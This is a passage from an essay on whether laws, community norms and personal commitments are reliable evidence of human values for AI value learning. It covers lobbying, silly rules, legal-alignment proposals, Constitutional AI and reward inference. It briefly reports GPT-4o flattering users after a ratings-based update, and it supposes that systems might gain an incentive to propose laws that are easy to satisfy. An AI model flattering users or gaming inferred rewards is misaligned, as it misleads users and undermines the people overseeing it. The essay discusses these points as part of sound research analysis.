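A law can fail to reflect the values of the people it restrains when they have no say in it. In 1860, about 57% of South Carolina's population was enslaved and could not vote. The state's slave laws reflected the wishes of slaveholders and perhaps of other white voters. A learner that took these laws as evidence of what South Carolinians valued would be wrong about most of the state's people.

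Such laws can still be informative about the people they restrain, if the learner treats a ban as evidence that some people wanted to do what it forbids. South Carolina's legislators made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, which they would have had little reason to do unless some enslaved people wanted to learn and others were willing to teach them. Likewise, the patrols that hunted for runaways are evidence of how much enslaved people wanted to escape.

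After 1900, lawmakers across the South ordered streetcar companies to separate passengers by race. According to Jennifer Roback's *The Political Economy of Segregation* (1986), the companies often resisted, partly because separate seating was expensive. Black passengers, most of whom could no longer vote, boycotted the streetcars in more than 25 cities, and many walked to work. In this case everyday behavior is much better evidence of people's values than the law, because walking for miles was a real sacrifice, whereas white voters gave up very little by supporting segregation.

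To decide which laws to discount, the learner could check whether the people a law restrained were able to vote and to criticize it safely. The slave laws fail this test whatever one thinks of their content. Telling the learner to ignore unjust laws would be circular, because identifying them depends on the values it is trying to learn. The test can still miss bad values, because people with a vote can also absorb them from the laws they grew up with, as Huckleberry Finn did.

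### Laws that an industry wanted

Import limits keep sugar prices in the United States well above the world price. Each consumer pays only a few extra dollars a year and so has little reason to write to Congress, while a few thousand growers have a great deal to gain and lobby hard to keep the limits. The growers would lobby whether or not the public supported the limits, so the law is poor evidence that Americans want higher sugar prices.

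A learner can take this into account if it knows where the affected industry stood. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Position of the industry | Probability of the law if the public wants it | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbies for it | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Takes no position | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Lobbies against it | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |

A law that passes despite a powerful opponent is much stronger evidence of public support than one with a wealthy sponsor. But sponsors often stay out of sight. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers benefit when a town bans Sunday liquor sales. The Baptists publicly make the moral case for the ban, while the bootleggers quietly profit from the lack of competition. A value learner that studied only the speeches would miss the bootleggers' interest and overestimate how strongly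 the law indicates public support.

### Silly rules

A rule can also survive without expressing a value or making anyone richer. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield define silly rules as rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. A requirement to wear a necktie in parliament might be one.

"Legible Normativity for AI Alignment: The Value of Silly Rules" models a community whose rules are worth following only if enough members will punish people who break them. Members can't see in advance who will do this. Serious offenses such as theft may be too rare to show them, but people often break silly rules, such as a requirement to wear a necktie. When someone scolds a colleague for forgetting a necktie, others learn that people still enforce the rules. In the model, communities with silly rules coped better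 when members became less confident in enforcement, provided the silly rules took little effort to follow.

Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) later found a similar benefit in an experiment with simulated agents, whose world contained a berry that was poisonous only after a delay. The agents learned to enforce and obey a taboo on the poisonous berry more quickly when a harmless berry was also taboo.

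If communities require neckties about equally often whether or not their members like them, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the rule is little evidence that members like neckties. Scolding people who break the rule is better evidence that members value living among people who follow rules. A learner that observed the scolding might mistake this for caring deeply about neckties. One way to check is to ask members whether they would mind if everyone switched to scarves on the same day.

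Calling a rule silly is a normative assumption, though. A religious ban on certain foods may have no effect on welfare that an outsider can detect, yet believers may care about it more than almost anything else. What people give up to follow a rule can help a learner distinguish silly rules from rules people value for their own sake. Silly rules are useful in the model only while they require little sacrifice, so someone who goes hungry rather than eat forbidden food is probably doing more than showing the neighbors that the rules still hold.

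## Proposals to teach AI systems human values from law

A dress code, a limit on sugar imports and a ban on murder can all be valid law, but they provide very different amounts of evidence about what people value. Many proposals to use law in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, don't need that evidence because they use law for other purposes.

Suppose the drinker's town bans alcohol sales after ten. An assistant can treat the ban as a constraint and refuse to order wine at eleven. It can also use lawyers' methods for interpreting vague instructions when the drinker asks for "something nice for dinner". Or it can treat the ban as evidence that people in the town value sleep or sobriety. Only this last use is value learning. An assistant could obey every law without learning anything about what the residents care about.

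A law can also bind people without showing what they value. For example, drivers must keep to one side of the road, but it makes no difference which side the law chooses. A repealed statute no longer binds anyone, but it may still be good evidence of what an earlier generation valued.

### Obeying the law

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, credits Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues with perhaps the fullest defense of teaching AI systems to follow legal rules. O'Keefe had earlier sketched a procedure for this. If an action is clearly illegal, the system doesn't take it. If it might be illegal, the system asks a human or AI adviser about the likely legal consequences and weighs them against the benefit to the user. Otherwise it goes ahead. The procedure doesn't require the system to know why a law was passed.

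Johnston, whose motto was "Do as we say, not as we do", has a broader plan in which societies start with their existing law and add three rules from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni that require an AI system to obey the laws that apply to its human operator, disclose that it isn't human, and keep confidential information private unless its source agrees otherwise. Johnston thinks this would prevent most catastrophes. For example, a system with the goal of turning the Earth into paperclips would break laws on finance, competition and pollution long before it finished, and the authorities would step in. This would work only if the authorities could stop such a system. Johnston wants better lawmaking and enforcement to take priority over further AI development.

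Johnston also counts contracts, professional codes, homeowners' rules and even the laws of chess as law. This strengthens the case for learning from rules, because doctors and chess players accept rules that restrain themselves, so those rules are closer to voluntary commitments than most statutes are. But Johnston doesn't sort rules by whom they restrain. A homeowner who votes to ban boats from driveways, for example, may not own a boat and so may be restraining only their neighbors.

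*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes three research directions: designing AI systems to comply with rules from legitimate institutions, adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide how systems reason, and using legal concepts as a template for solving problems of trust and cooperation. None of these requires a system to infer what people value. A legitimate rule deserves obedience because of how a legislature made it, even if most people dislike it, so the frequent mismatch between law and public opinion matters much less here. But obeying the law doesn't help an assistant choose between two legal options, such as wine and tea.

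### Interpreting vague instructions

Nobody can tell a system in advance how good every action would be in every situation. John Nay, who founded the legal AI company Norm Ai, points out that people who write contracts have the same problem. In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, he suggests that AI systems fill the gaps as lawyers do, using standards such as "reasonable", whose meaning courts have worked out over many cases.

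Boeglin applies this to a robot told to carry a box across an office as fast as possible. A valuable vase stands in the way, and the instructions don't mention it. A contract for the same job would include an implied duty to act reasonably, so the robot should go around the vase. Reasonable conduct can differ from what people usually do. In 1932 a US court held that it was unreasonable to send out a tugboat without a radio, although most of the industry did so. A system that learned only from the industry's practice would have learned to do the same.

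Legal rules about agents, people who act on someone else's behalf, apply more directly to the drinker. According to Boeglin, an agent generally has to follow the plain meaning of a person's instructions, read in context. The agent can't override them based on the person's past choices or the agent's own idea of what would be best, except in limited circumstances such as diminished capacity. An agent who notices two plausible meanings should usually ask before acting.

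Boeglin gives the example of a recovering gambling addict who slips and asks an assistant to bet his daughter's college fund on the Super Bowl. Suppose he told the assistant a month ago never to place a bet. Under agency law, people can normally change their instructions to an agent, so the new instruction has authority and the assistant places the bet unless the addiction amounts to diminished capacity. But the older instruction may be much better evidence of what he values. Because agency law generally gives no special force to promises people make to themselves, an assistant that used it to interpret requests might have to ignore the kind of restraint that a value learner should take seriously.

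*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI models with judges. A judge extrapolates from earlier cases and a model from its training data, and in both cases several answers can fit. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should then choose the reading that puts the law in its best moral light. Caputo sees a similar approach in Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefers reasoning by analogy from past cases, and some AI researchers have drawn on his work to build collections of cases for models to reason from.

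Caputo thinks that rules and decided cases need each other. A rule against vehicles in the park is unclear until someone decides whether it covers bicycles. Decisions about bicycles and ambulances, in turn, help with skateboards only if we know which similarities matter. Caputo proposes a hierarchy of principles that people refine by discussing concrete cases, with each decision guiding later ones. Such decisions can still be overturned. Sunstein once listed *Roe v. Wade*, the US abortion ruling, among the fixed points of American law, and the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

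Sunstein also observes that people can agree on a legal result without agreeing on the reasons for it. This helps a society whose members disagree about morality, but it complicates value learning, because a law such as the ten o'clock closing rule may not reflect any single value.

### Reading values from statutes

Nay made the most direct case for law as evidence of values in a 2023 article, arguing that AI systems should aim at "democratically endorsed law" instead of an ethical theory chosen by their developers. Philosophers don't agree on a theory, and there is no accepted procedure for choosing one or updating it as people's views change. Democracies already have procedures for collecting and combining people's preferences and for revising the result. A system that learned from current law would pick up each revision automatically.

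Nay argues that law both shapes what people do and records what they care about. He gives the example of the Endangered Species Act, which reflects a view of how people should treat nature. Other laws, such as a ban on using a phone while driving, mainly reflect beliefs about risk. Nay also follows McAdams in treating legislation as a guide to public attitudes, and prefers it to polls partly because pollsters ignore most local questions. But evidence from referendums suggests that legislators often depart from public opinion.

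Even when legislators reflect public opinion, their values can be hard to separate from their beliefs. Suppose they ban drivers from using phones in order to save lives, and the ban deprives drivers of convenience worth $1 billion a year. If the legislators expect it to save 100 lives a year, they must value each life at $10 million or more. If they expect it to save 1,000, a value of $1 million is enough. The text of the ban is the same in both cases, so a learner would also have to find out what the legislators believed, perhaps from committee reports. If they were badly misinformed, a learner that assumed they had the facts right would misjudge their values.

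Nay concedes that law reflects the distribution of political power and is "not a perfect aggregation of human values". Nay proposes weighting each law by how well it expresses people's views, with an allowance for historical injustices, but leaves the method for future research. This is a large gap, because without weights a learner would treat limits on sugar as seriously as the ban on murder. To work out the weights, it would need information that statutes don't contain, such as who could vote, who lobbied and whom each law restrains.

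Johnston goes further than Nay and calls democratic law and consensus ethics essentially equivalent. Johnston describes a legal system as a core of moral values surrounded by a shell of detailed rules, and argues that judges should favor the core when the two conflict. Johnston finds these core values in texts such as the US Declaration of Independence, which proclaims equality and liberty. But Johnston acknowledges that equality has only recently begun to apply to everyone. Many of the men who signed the declaration owned slaves, so it is safer to treat such passages as statements than as commitments. Johnston also recommends that lawmakers spell out their core values more clearly, which suggests that an AI system would have trouble finding them in existing laws.

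Boeglin mostly uses law as a model of good conduct for AI systems to imitate, but also treats it as evidence of a society's ethics. Criminal and constitutional law mainly show what people shouldn't do, while public budgets show what a society wants to support. Boeglin suggests that a system might conclude from budgets that people generally value childhood education more than adult education, and local sports teams more than graffiti collectives.

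The inference about schools is plausible, since many taxpayers without young children support them. The inference about sports teams is weaker, because a team owner, like the sugar growers, has far more reason to lobby than any one taxpayer and can also threaten to move the team. Graffiti artists may lack a similar subsidy only because they have no lobbyists.

A learner can also take a law's details too literally. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen distinguishes rules that guide the public from rules that guide officials. If the drinking age is 21, the police need an exact cutoff to enforce it, but hardly anyone thinks that drinking becomes safe on a person's 21st birthday. The law is evidence that people worry about young drinkers, but the exact age is partly a convenience for the police.

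### Learning from judges

Boeglin agrees with Johnston that watching ordinary people won't teach a system ethics, because people often act badly, but thinks a system could learn what is legal by applying inverse reinforcement learning to judges. This proposal relies on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s famous and disputed definition of law as just a prediction of what courts will do.

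If Holmes was right, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not prevent an AI system from learning the law. Under the theorem, a learner can still predict behavior perfectly but cannot recover the values behind it, and by Holmes's definition, predicting judges' rulings perfectly would mean knowing the law perfectly. Boeglin claims no more than this, and notes that AI systems are already very good at predicting rulings.

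Inferring values from the same rulings would be a mistake, because judges have to follow precedents they disagree with. Caputo quotes the view that this is the whole point of precedent. Suppose a tenant has missed two payments and the lease clearly allows eviction. A strict judge might order it 98% of the time and a sympathetic one 90%, so an eviction order favors strictness by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If the judges are instead sentencing a shoplifter and can choose from a wide range, the strict judge might impose the maximum 60% of the time and the sympathetic one 20%, so a maximum sentence favors strictness by a ratio of 3.

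Rulings are most informative about values when the law leaves judges free to choose, but the values are then the judges' own. Judges are few, have similar training and may not resemble the public. Court records are also selective, because people tend to settle disputes when the outcome is obvious. A system trained only on rulings might overestimate how often contracts lead to disputes.

### Following norms as people enforce them

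The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield disagrees with treating a fixed document as the source of values, and thinks an AI system should instead be able to recognize and follow the norms a community maintains in practice. In a 2019 paper on incomplete contracts, Hadfield and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that robots need to count their community's disapproval against an action, as people naturally do. Nay makes the same comparison with contracts but draws the opposite conclusion, that systems should learn from legal texts and data.

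Suppose the speed limit on a road is 55, drivers usually go 60, and the police stop only those who go faster than 65. The statute describes the norm poorly. Law may be an even worse guide to queueing for a bus, which people take seriously although no law mentions it. A system that could track current norms would also notice a change as soon as people stopped objecting to something, possibly decades before anyone repealed the relevant law.

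Hadfield's proposal differs from learning from what people do most often. Almost everyone lies occasionally, but people still criticize liars. Even where lying is common, that criticism is evidence of a standard that a learner would miss if it only counted lies.

However, the people who criticize can be wrong. Huckleberry Finn's neighbors would have condemned him for helping Jim escape, and a system that followed their norms would have turned Jim in. Legislators can at least debate a law in public before they adopt it, and anyone can read the text and object to it. An unwritten norm is harder to inspect, and a learner's record of who gets criticized may be as skewed as any other record of conduct.

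Hadfield also co-wrote the paper by Kolt and colleagues, so she and Nay agree that law matters. They disagree about whether a system can learn what it needs from legal texts without also learning how people apply and enforce norms.

### Four objections, and one about the gaps

Boeglin considers four objections to aligning AI systems with law, one of which is that law can be unrepresentative and can entrench existing inequalities. Boeglin replies that we should then reform the law for everyone, since it isn't clear why AI systems should live by different rules from ours, and that the alternatives have less claim to legitimacy. This is a reasonable defense of obeying the law, but it doesn't support using law as evidence of human values, because a law that a small group pushed through is misleading about public values whether or not people ought to obey it.

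Boeglin also argues that inconsistencies in the law make its broad purposes harder to understand more than they make it hard to apply. This is a bigger problem for a value learner, which mainly needs to infer those purposes, than for a system that only has to follow specific rules, such as the hours when wine may be sold.

Another objection is that law is burdensome. The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulations, and Boeglin accepts that nobody can comply with all of them. A system could concentrate on rules that carry serious penalties and that officials regularly enforce. This answer is sensible, but it makes the system rely on everyday conduct again, because it has to observe what police and courts do to find out which rules those are.

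Legislators wrote the law with humans in mind, so some rules may need adjusting for AI systems. Boeglin's example is the ban on conflicts of interest, which exists because human agents are tempted to put themselves first. An AI system might not be tempted in this way, but its developer could still build in a bias toward the developer's own products. Boeglin therefore thinks that such rules remain useful, and that lawyers should work out which others need adjusting. The law's focus on humans is less of a problem for value learning, because rules designed around human weaknesses can help a system learn about people. However, the system might mistake a precaution against temptation for something people value in itself.

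The most serious objection for a value learner is that law is incomplete. It forbids some actions and leaves people to choose among the rest. Boeglin replies that AI systems will mostly act on someone's behalf, so when the law has no answer, a system can defer to that person's ethical views. This doesn't settle the drinker's case. Wine and tea are both legal, so the assistant has to defer to the drinker, whose key and bottle are evidence of conflicting preferences.

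Critics on AI safety forums think this incompleteness follows from law's purpose. Law mainly stops people from harming or obstructing one another, and otherwise leaves them free to pursue what they value. Lying to a friend and making a child cry are usually legal, but most people would want an AI system to know that they are bad. Two neighbors might also obey the same laws while one devotes her life to a choir and the other to sailing, and a system that knew only those laws could not tell which neighbor valued which.

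The critics are right that law leaves out most of what individuals care about, although an omission can itself be evidence of what people value. A constitution that forbids the government to interfere with worship is some evidence that people value choosing their own religion, but it doesn't show which religion they would choose. Nay accepts that law is clearer about what to avoid than about which goals to pursue. In Nay's proposal, public law mainly limits the harm an AI system does to others, while the user's instructions, and perhaps ethical outlook, supply its goals.

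### Experiments with written rules

Developers have already trained AI systems on documents they call constitutions. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a written principle and revises it. It later compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and these comparisons guide further training. Anthropic published a list of Claude's principles in 2023. Some came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including one that favors answers supporting freedom, equality and brotherhood. Others came from sources such as Apple's terms of service.

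The declaration had unusually wide support. In 1948, 48 governments voted for it, none voted against it and eight abstained. But it wasn't legally binding, so governments gave up little by supporting it. Boeglin adds that it is of limited use in daily life, where few decisions involve slavery or torture, and that countries agree less about the rights it lists to things like housing and healthcare. Claude's developers chose the text and trained the model to apply it, so the model didn't have to infer from the declaration what people value.

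In 2023, Anthropic also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with the company's own list. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's, and did about as well in language and mathematics. The process was more democratic, but the rules restrained a chatbot, so participants gave up almost nothing by voting for them. Their votes are, as evidence of human values, closer to survey answers than to a voluntary commitment.

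In their 2026 constitution for Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues rely less on borrowed rules. They set a few firm limits but mostly explain their reasons and ask Claude to use judgment, drawing on what people have learned through culture, history, philosophy and practice. Respect for the rule of law is one consideration among many, and conscience is meant to be a backstop if the law permits something terrible. This approach avoids treating statutes as a complete account of ethics. But a model that draws on the whole human record needs some way to handle that record's biases, including people's tendency to portray themselves flatteringly.

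A written rule doesn't fully determine how a model behaves. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by He, Nadeem and colleagues, used 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations and found that different models could disagree about whether an answer complied with the same rule. Telling the models how to interpret the rules, as legal conventions do for judges, changed their verdicts and made them agree more often. Rewriting ambiguous rules also increased agreement. More agreement makes systems more predictable, but the models could all agree on a reading that the people who wrote the rule would have rejected.

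Researchers at Google DeepMind worked in the other direction, from cases to rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of dangerous or undesirable situations based partly on hospital injury reports. They had AI models write rules from such data and then amend them to handle finer distinctions. With the best of these constitutions, a model's judgments about what a robot should do matched human judgments 84.3% of the time, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or no constitution.

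Although rules derived from examples did better than human-written constitutions, this experiment doesn't test whether the rules a community adopts to restrain its own members are good evidence of its values. The human-written constitutions in the comparison were instructions for robots, and no community had adopted them for itself. The benchmark also measured only how well the model could apply rules it had been given, so the model didn't have to work out people's values from their laws.

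To test law as evidence, researchers would need to know people's values from some other source. They could give one model a town's bylaws and another a record of what its residents do. Both models would then predict how the residents would vote, after a week of discussion, on something neither source covers, such as closing the main street to cars. The researchers could repeat the test using only bylaws that restrain the people who voted for them. If those bylaws led to better predictions than the rest, that would support the conditional version of the thesis, at least for values that people express after discussion.

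## How much weight each kind of evidence should get

A learner that uses both a town's bylaws and its residents' everyday conduct needs a common way to interpret them. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose treating every signal a person gives as a choice from a set of options, made more or less in line with the reward function the learner is trying to infer.

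### Options, meaning and reliability

Suppose a robot is rolling toward a vase, and a person can either switch it off, which leaves it where it is, or do nothing, which lets it break the vase. If they switch it off, the learner can treat that as a preference for the first result over the second. Jeon and colleagues call the step from an option to its result "grounding". The learner also needs a rationality parameter α for this kind of choice, and can then use the softmax formula to calculate how probable the choice is under each candidate reward function.

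Jeon and colleagues apply this to demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even the state of a room. For example, a carpet that no one has walked on suggests that people chose to walk around it. Researchers still use the approach, as in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026). The drinker's two acts and a vote on early closing fit the same form.

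| Signal | Options | What the choice leads to | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking tonight | Wine or tea | One evening and the morning after | Probably low at nine in the evening |
| Giving away the cellar key | Keep it, give it away, or give it away and keep a spare | As many evenings without wine as the drinker expects | Higher if the drinker is calm and has done it before |
| Voting to close the bars at ten | Yes, no, or stay at home | The town with or without the rule | Higher if voters understand the rule |

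The learner usually has to assume which options a person was choosing between, and it can easily get them wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that they like flashy packaging. In simulations, such mistakes often made no difference to what the robot did next, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. The same can happen with votes. Someone who wants bars to close at midnight may vote for ten o'clock because the only alternative on the ballot is no limit, and a learner that assumes midnight was also on the ballot will conclude that they prefer ten.

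The consequences the drinker expects from the choice can matter even more. Suppose the learner is deciding whether the drinker values each evening of tea above wine by 1 or wine above tea by 1, and sets α at 0.1. If the drinker expects giving away the key to replace thirty evenings of wine with tea, the likelihood ratio is e³, or about 20, in favor of the tea preference. If the drinker expects to buy a bottle elsewhere on all but three of those evenings, the ratio is only about 1.35, and giving away the key is negligible evidence.

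With α = 2, a preference of 1 for early closing, and a vote that decides the matter, a yes vote has a ratio of 7.4. But in a town of 1,000 voters, one vote may have only about one chance in a thousand of deciding the result. If the learner takes that into account, the ratio drops to 1.002 and the vote provides almost no evidence. People don't vote at random, so the learner needs a different assumption. It could assume that people vote as if the decision were theirs, which makes a vote evidence of the law they want, or that they vote to express an opinion, which makes a vote more like a survey answer.

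In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recommend estimating a separate α for each kind of signal to reflect its reliability. They gave people goals, measured how well their choices served those goals, and used the result to interpret later choices. This worked better than setting α to 1 by default, especially when people chose badly. As in the earlier grid-world tests, overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it.

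That method is hard to apply to the drinker because no experimenter can assign someone a wish to be sober. Researchers would need drinkers whose wishes they already knew from another source. If those who wanted to stop still drank on 60% of nights, the softmax formula would fit their behavior best at α = 0. This setting ignores the drinking, which is at least safer than treating it as evidence of what they want.

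### Twenty nights of drinking

To combine several signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities. This is correct if the signals are independent once we know the reward function, which is the simplification we made for a single night at the start. Giving away the key had a likelihood ratio of 10, and a night of drinking had a ratio of 2/3. If the drinker now drinks for twenty nights in a row, then

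1 × 10 × (2/3)²⁰ ≈ 0.003,

because (2/3)²⁰ is about 0.0003. After one night, the probability that the drinker wants to stop was 87%. After twenty it is 0.3%. The odds turn against the key on the sixth night, and by the end of the month hardly any commitment could restore them.

But the nights aren't independent. Someone who drank on Monday out of habit will probably drink on Tuesday for the same reason, whether or not they want to stop. The figures below are invented, but they match the original table for any single night.

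| | Share with a strong habit | Nights they drink, with the habit | Nights they drink, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to stop | 50% | 96% | 24% |
| Content | 75% | 96% | 72% |

On a given night, 60% of the people who want to stop and 90% of those who are content will drink, so the ratio is 2/3 as before. About 22% of the first group and 33% of the second will drink on all twenty nights, again a ratio of 2/3. The first night was weak evidence of contentment, and the other nineteen added almost nothing because nearly everyone who drinks on all twenty nights has the habit. The key still multiplies the odds that the drinker wants to stop by 10, and the probability is still 87%.

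The learner doesn't have to know in advance which model is right, but it does have to consider the possibility of a habit. Giving away the key and then drinking for twenty nights is about 21 times as probable under the habit model as under the independent one. A learner that gave the two models equal chances beforehand would end up about 83% sure that the drinker wants to stop. If the learner leaves out the habit model, its forecasts won't reveal the mistake, because it will still correctly predict that the drinker will open a bottle tomorrow.

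Habits are common enough for this to matter well beyond alcohol. *How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) studied people's behavior as they went about their days. University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) reports that habit triggered two-thirds of the behaviors, and that 46% were both habitual and in line with what people intended. Most of the habitual behaviors were therefore ones people intended. A habit is a reason to count twenty nights as roughly one piece of evidence, but not to assume that the person would rather be rid of it. Other causes can also link the nights, since the bottles might all be for the person's husband.

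A learner that treats every observation as a separate decision will usually give too much weight to behavior, because behavioral data are plentiful and commitments are rare. A phone can record thousands of taps a week from someone who decides once a year to use it less, and to such a learner the taps will outweigh the resolution, however serious it was. The same error can give commitments too much weight when many are made together, as when one majority passes twenty similar statutes in a session.

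Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release. Many quick reactions had outweighed a few considered judgments about how the model should behave, although those judgments were testers' doubts rather than commitments.

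### What happens when a learner trusts one signal too much

A designer might respond by giving commitments a very large weight, but this can also fail. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) presents a learner that combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. Nobody sets the weights by hand, because each signal's weight follows from the probabilities assumed for it. The learner did much better than one that trained a separate model on each kind of feedback and averaged the results, an approach close to that of *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025). In one grid world it scored 100, about the same as if it had known the true reward, while averaging scored 55.

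Baur and colleagues then gave the learner a wrong assumption about one type of signal at a time. When the assumption concerned comparisons, ratings or stops, the learner kept at least 90% of its normal performance. When it overestimated the reliability of demonstrations, its performance fell to between 38% and 50% of normal. In the grid worlds, it had received only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. But a demonstration is a whole sequence of actions, each of which counts as evidence, so one misjudged demonstration could override hundreds of other signals. A surrendered key could also override other evidence if a designer assumed that people never surrender keys by mistake. All the feedback in these tests was simulated, and real people may make mistakes in more complicated ways.

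### What raises or lowers a commitment's weight

The weight of a commitment should therefore depend on how often people would make it without holding the value. Six things affect this.

- The more a commitment costs the person who makes it, the fewer people will make it without wanting the restraint. The key's ratio of 10 came from probabilities of 20% and 2%. If a locksmith's fee deters half of the people who want to stop and nine-tenths of those who don't, the probabilities fall to 10% and 0.2%, and the ratio rises to 50.
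- It matters who is bound. Support for a rule should count for much less when it comes from people whom the rule will never affect.
- People need to know what the restraint will prevent and how often they have failed before.
- A commitment made in private is less likely to be a performance. The learner should also check for threats, since a frightened person may sign anything.
- Keeping a commitment after living with it is usually better evidence than making it.
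- Ease of exit works in both directions. If a restraint is hard to escape, accepting it is stronger evidence, but still having it a year later is weaker evidence.

It is safer to estimate how often people without the value would take the whole action than to give each condition its own multiplier, because separate multipliers can count overlapping evidence twice. For example, someone who secretly pays a locksmith has made a sacrifice and avoided an audience. Both facts make it less likely that they are pretending, but the secrecy adds less once the learner has allowed for the sacrifice. The learner would instead estimate how often people without the value would secretly pay a locksmith.

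The savers in the Philippines who left their money locked up for a second term met nearly all the conditions, at least if they had more than the opening deposit at stake. Stalin's constitutional promise of free speech met few of them, since he gave up little by making it and could ignore it at will. The woman with anorexia who had her kitchen locked met most of them, but her illness may have kept her from understanding the danger, and a sacrifice of any size can't make up for not understanding it.

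Her case also shows that the learner shouldn't simply add up points, because the conditions bear on two different questions. Most of them make it more certain that a person wants the restraint. Information and freedom from threats also bear on whether the person would endorse it on reflection.

### Behavior first, commitments first, or the norms of a role

At nine on a Tuesday evening, the drinker asks the assistant to order a bottle of wine. A designer who gives behavior the most weight would have the assistant place the order. Behavior covers thousands of small matters on which nobody makes a rule, such as which tea to buy, and it changes when people do. Relying on it also avoids holding people to promises they have outgrown. But habits, temptation and collective traps can all produce behavior that people would gladly be rid of. Some students, for example, use TikTok but would pay to have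 it gone from campus.

A designer who puts commitments first would have the assistant refuse the drinker's request. This respects a decision the drinker made while calm, and it keeps many similar evenings from outweighing that decision. But giving commitments absolute priority would mean ignoring the conditions in the previous section. It would also mean enforcing contracts that people signed carelessly, as many gym members did, and it would have required Huckleberry Finn to send the letter reporting Jim.

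*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, rejects the aim that both designers share. It argues that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms, and that preferences should serve only as data to help the system follow them. A general assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant, which doesn't presume to know what someone values. It recognizes that some choices are hard and leaves them to the person, while giving them good information to help them decide. It puts their values ahead of a momentary request that conflicts with them, but lets those values change. It also considers other people and may refuse to help with direct harm.

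This helps in the drinker's case because it separates what the assistant believes from what it is allowed to do. Even if the assistant is 87% sure that the drinker wants to stop, it might have no right to withhold a legal drink from an adult who insists. It could mention the key and then do as the drinker asks. A prison officer or a doctor with the same evidence might have to act differently because they have different duties.

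The paper also gives a reason to be careful about which tasks count as simple. It accepts that a single reward function can be adequate in narrow settings where people know how to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries. That is true of choosing between brands of rice, but a bottle of wine on the same list can involve a conflict over drinking that the buyer has been unable to settle for years.

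Still, norms for a role don't remove the need to weigh evidence. An assistant that gives values priority over requests has to find out what those values are, and developers need evidence about what the norms are. Asking people what a good assistant would do may give a different answer from counting which assistant they return to. GPT-4o's users, for example, liked the flattering version. It seems most defensible to estimate values from all the evidence, with no fixed ranking between behavior and commitments, and to use the norms of the role to decide how far the assistant may act on the estimate.

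### Laws written for machines to learn from

A law can also become weaker evidence of human values when people know that AI systems will learn from it. Suppose planning systems used by developers take council resolutions as evidence of what residents value. Councils pass a resolution praising live music in 40% of towns where residents care about it and in 5% of towns where they don't, a likelihood ratio of 8. A nightclub chain notices this and, in each group of towns, persuades half of the councils that haven't passed a resolution to pass one. The figures rise to 70% and 52.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.3. If the systems keep using 8, they will overestimate the strength of this evidence and make many planning decisions that favor the chain.

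People can fake behavior too, for instance by paying for clicks. But misrepresenting the behavior of a million people requires faking a large share of their records, whereas a single statute can change what a learner infers about all of them. Symbolic laws are the easiest to exploit, because opponents have little reason to fight a declaration that nobody has to obey.

AI systems could have a similar effect without any lobbyist. Legislators already have reason to use them for drafting. If one system drafts a bylaw and a later system learns values from it, the later system is learning partly from the earlier one. Any bias in the earlier system could then look like evidence of what the public wants, and grow stronger with each round. A system rewarded for satisfying the values it infers would also have an incentive to suggest laws that are easy to satisfy. Some advocates of learning values from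 law therefore want to reserve lawmaking for humans. That would prevent AI systems from enacting laws themselves, but a human legislator could still enact an AI system's draft word for word.

A learner has some defenses against laws written to influence it. It could give more weight to laws that predate its use of law as evidence, though these will gradually go out of date. It could check whether a law requires sacrifices from its sponsors and whether it is funded and enforced, since these are harder to fake. It could also record who drafted each text and check its conclusions against surveys of the people the law restrains. Keeping the weights secret would make them harder to exploit, but citizens could not then challenge how a system had interpreted their laws.

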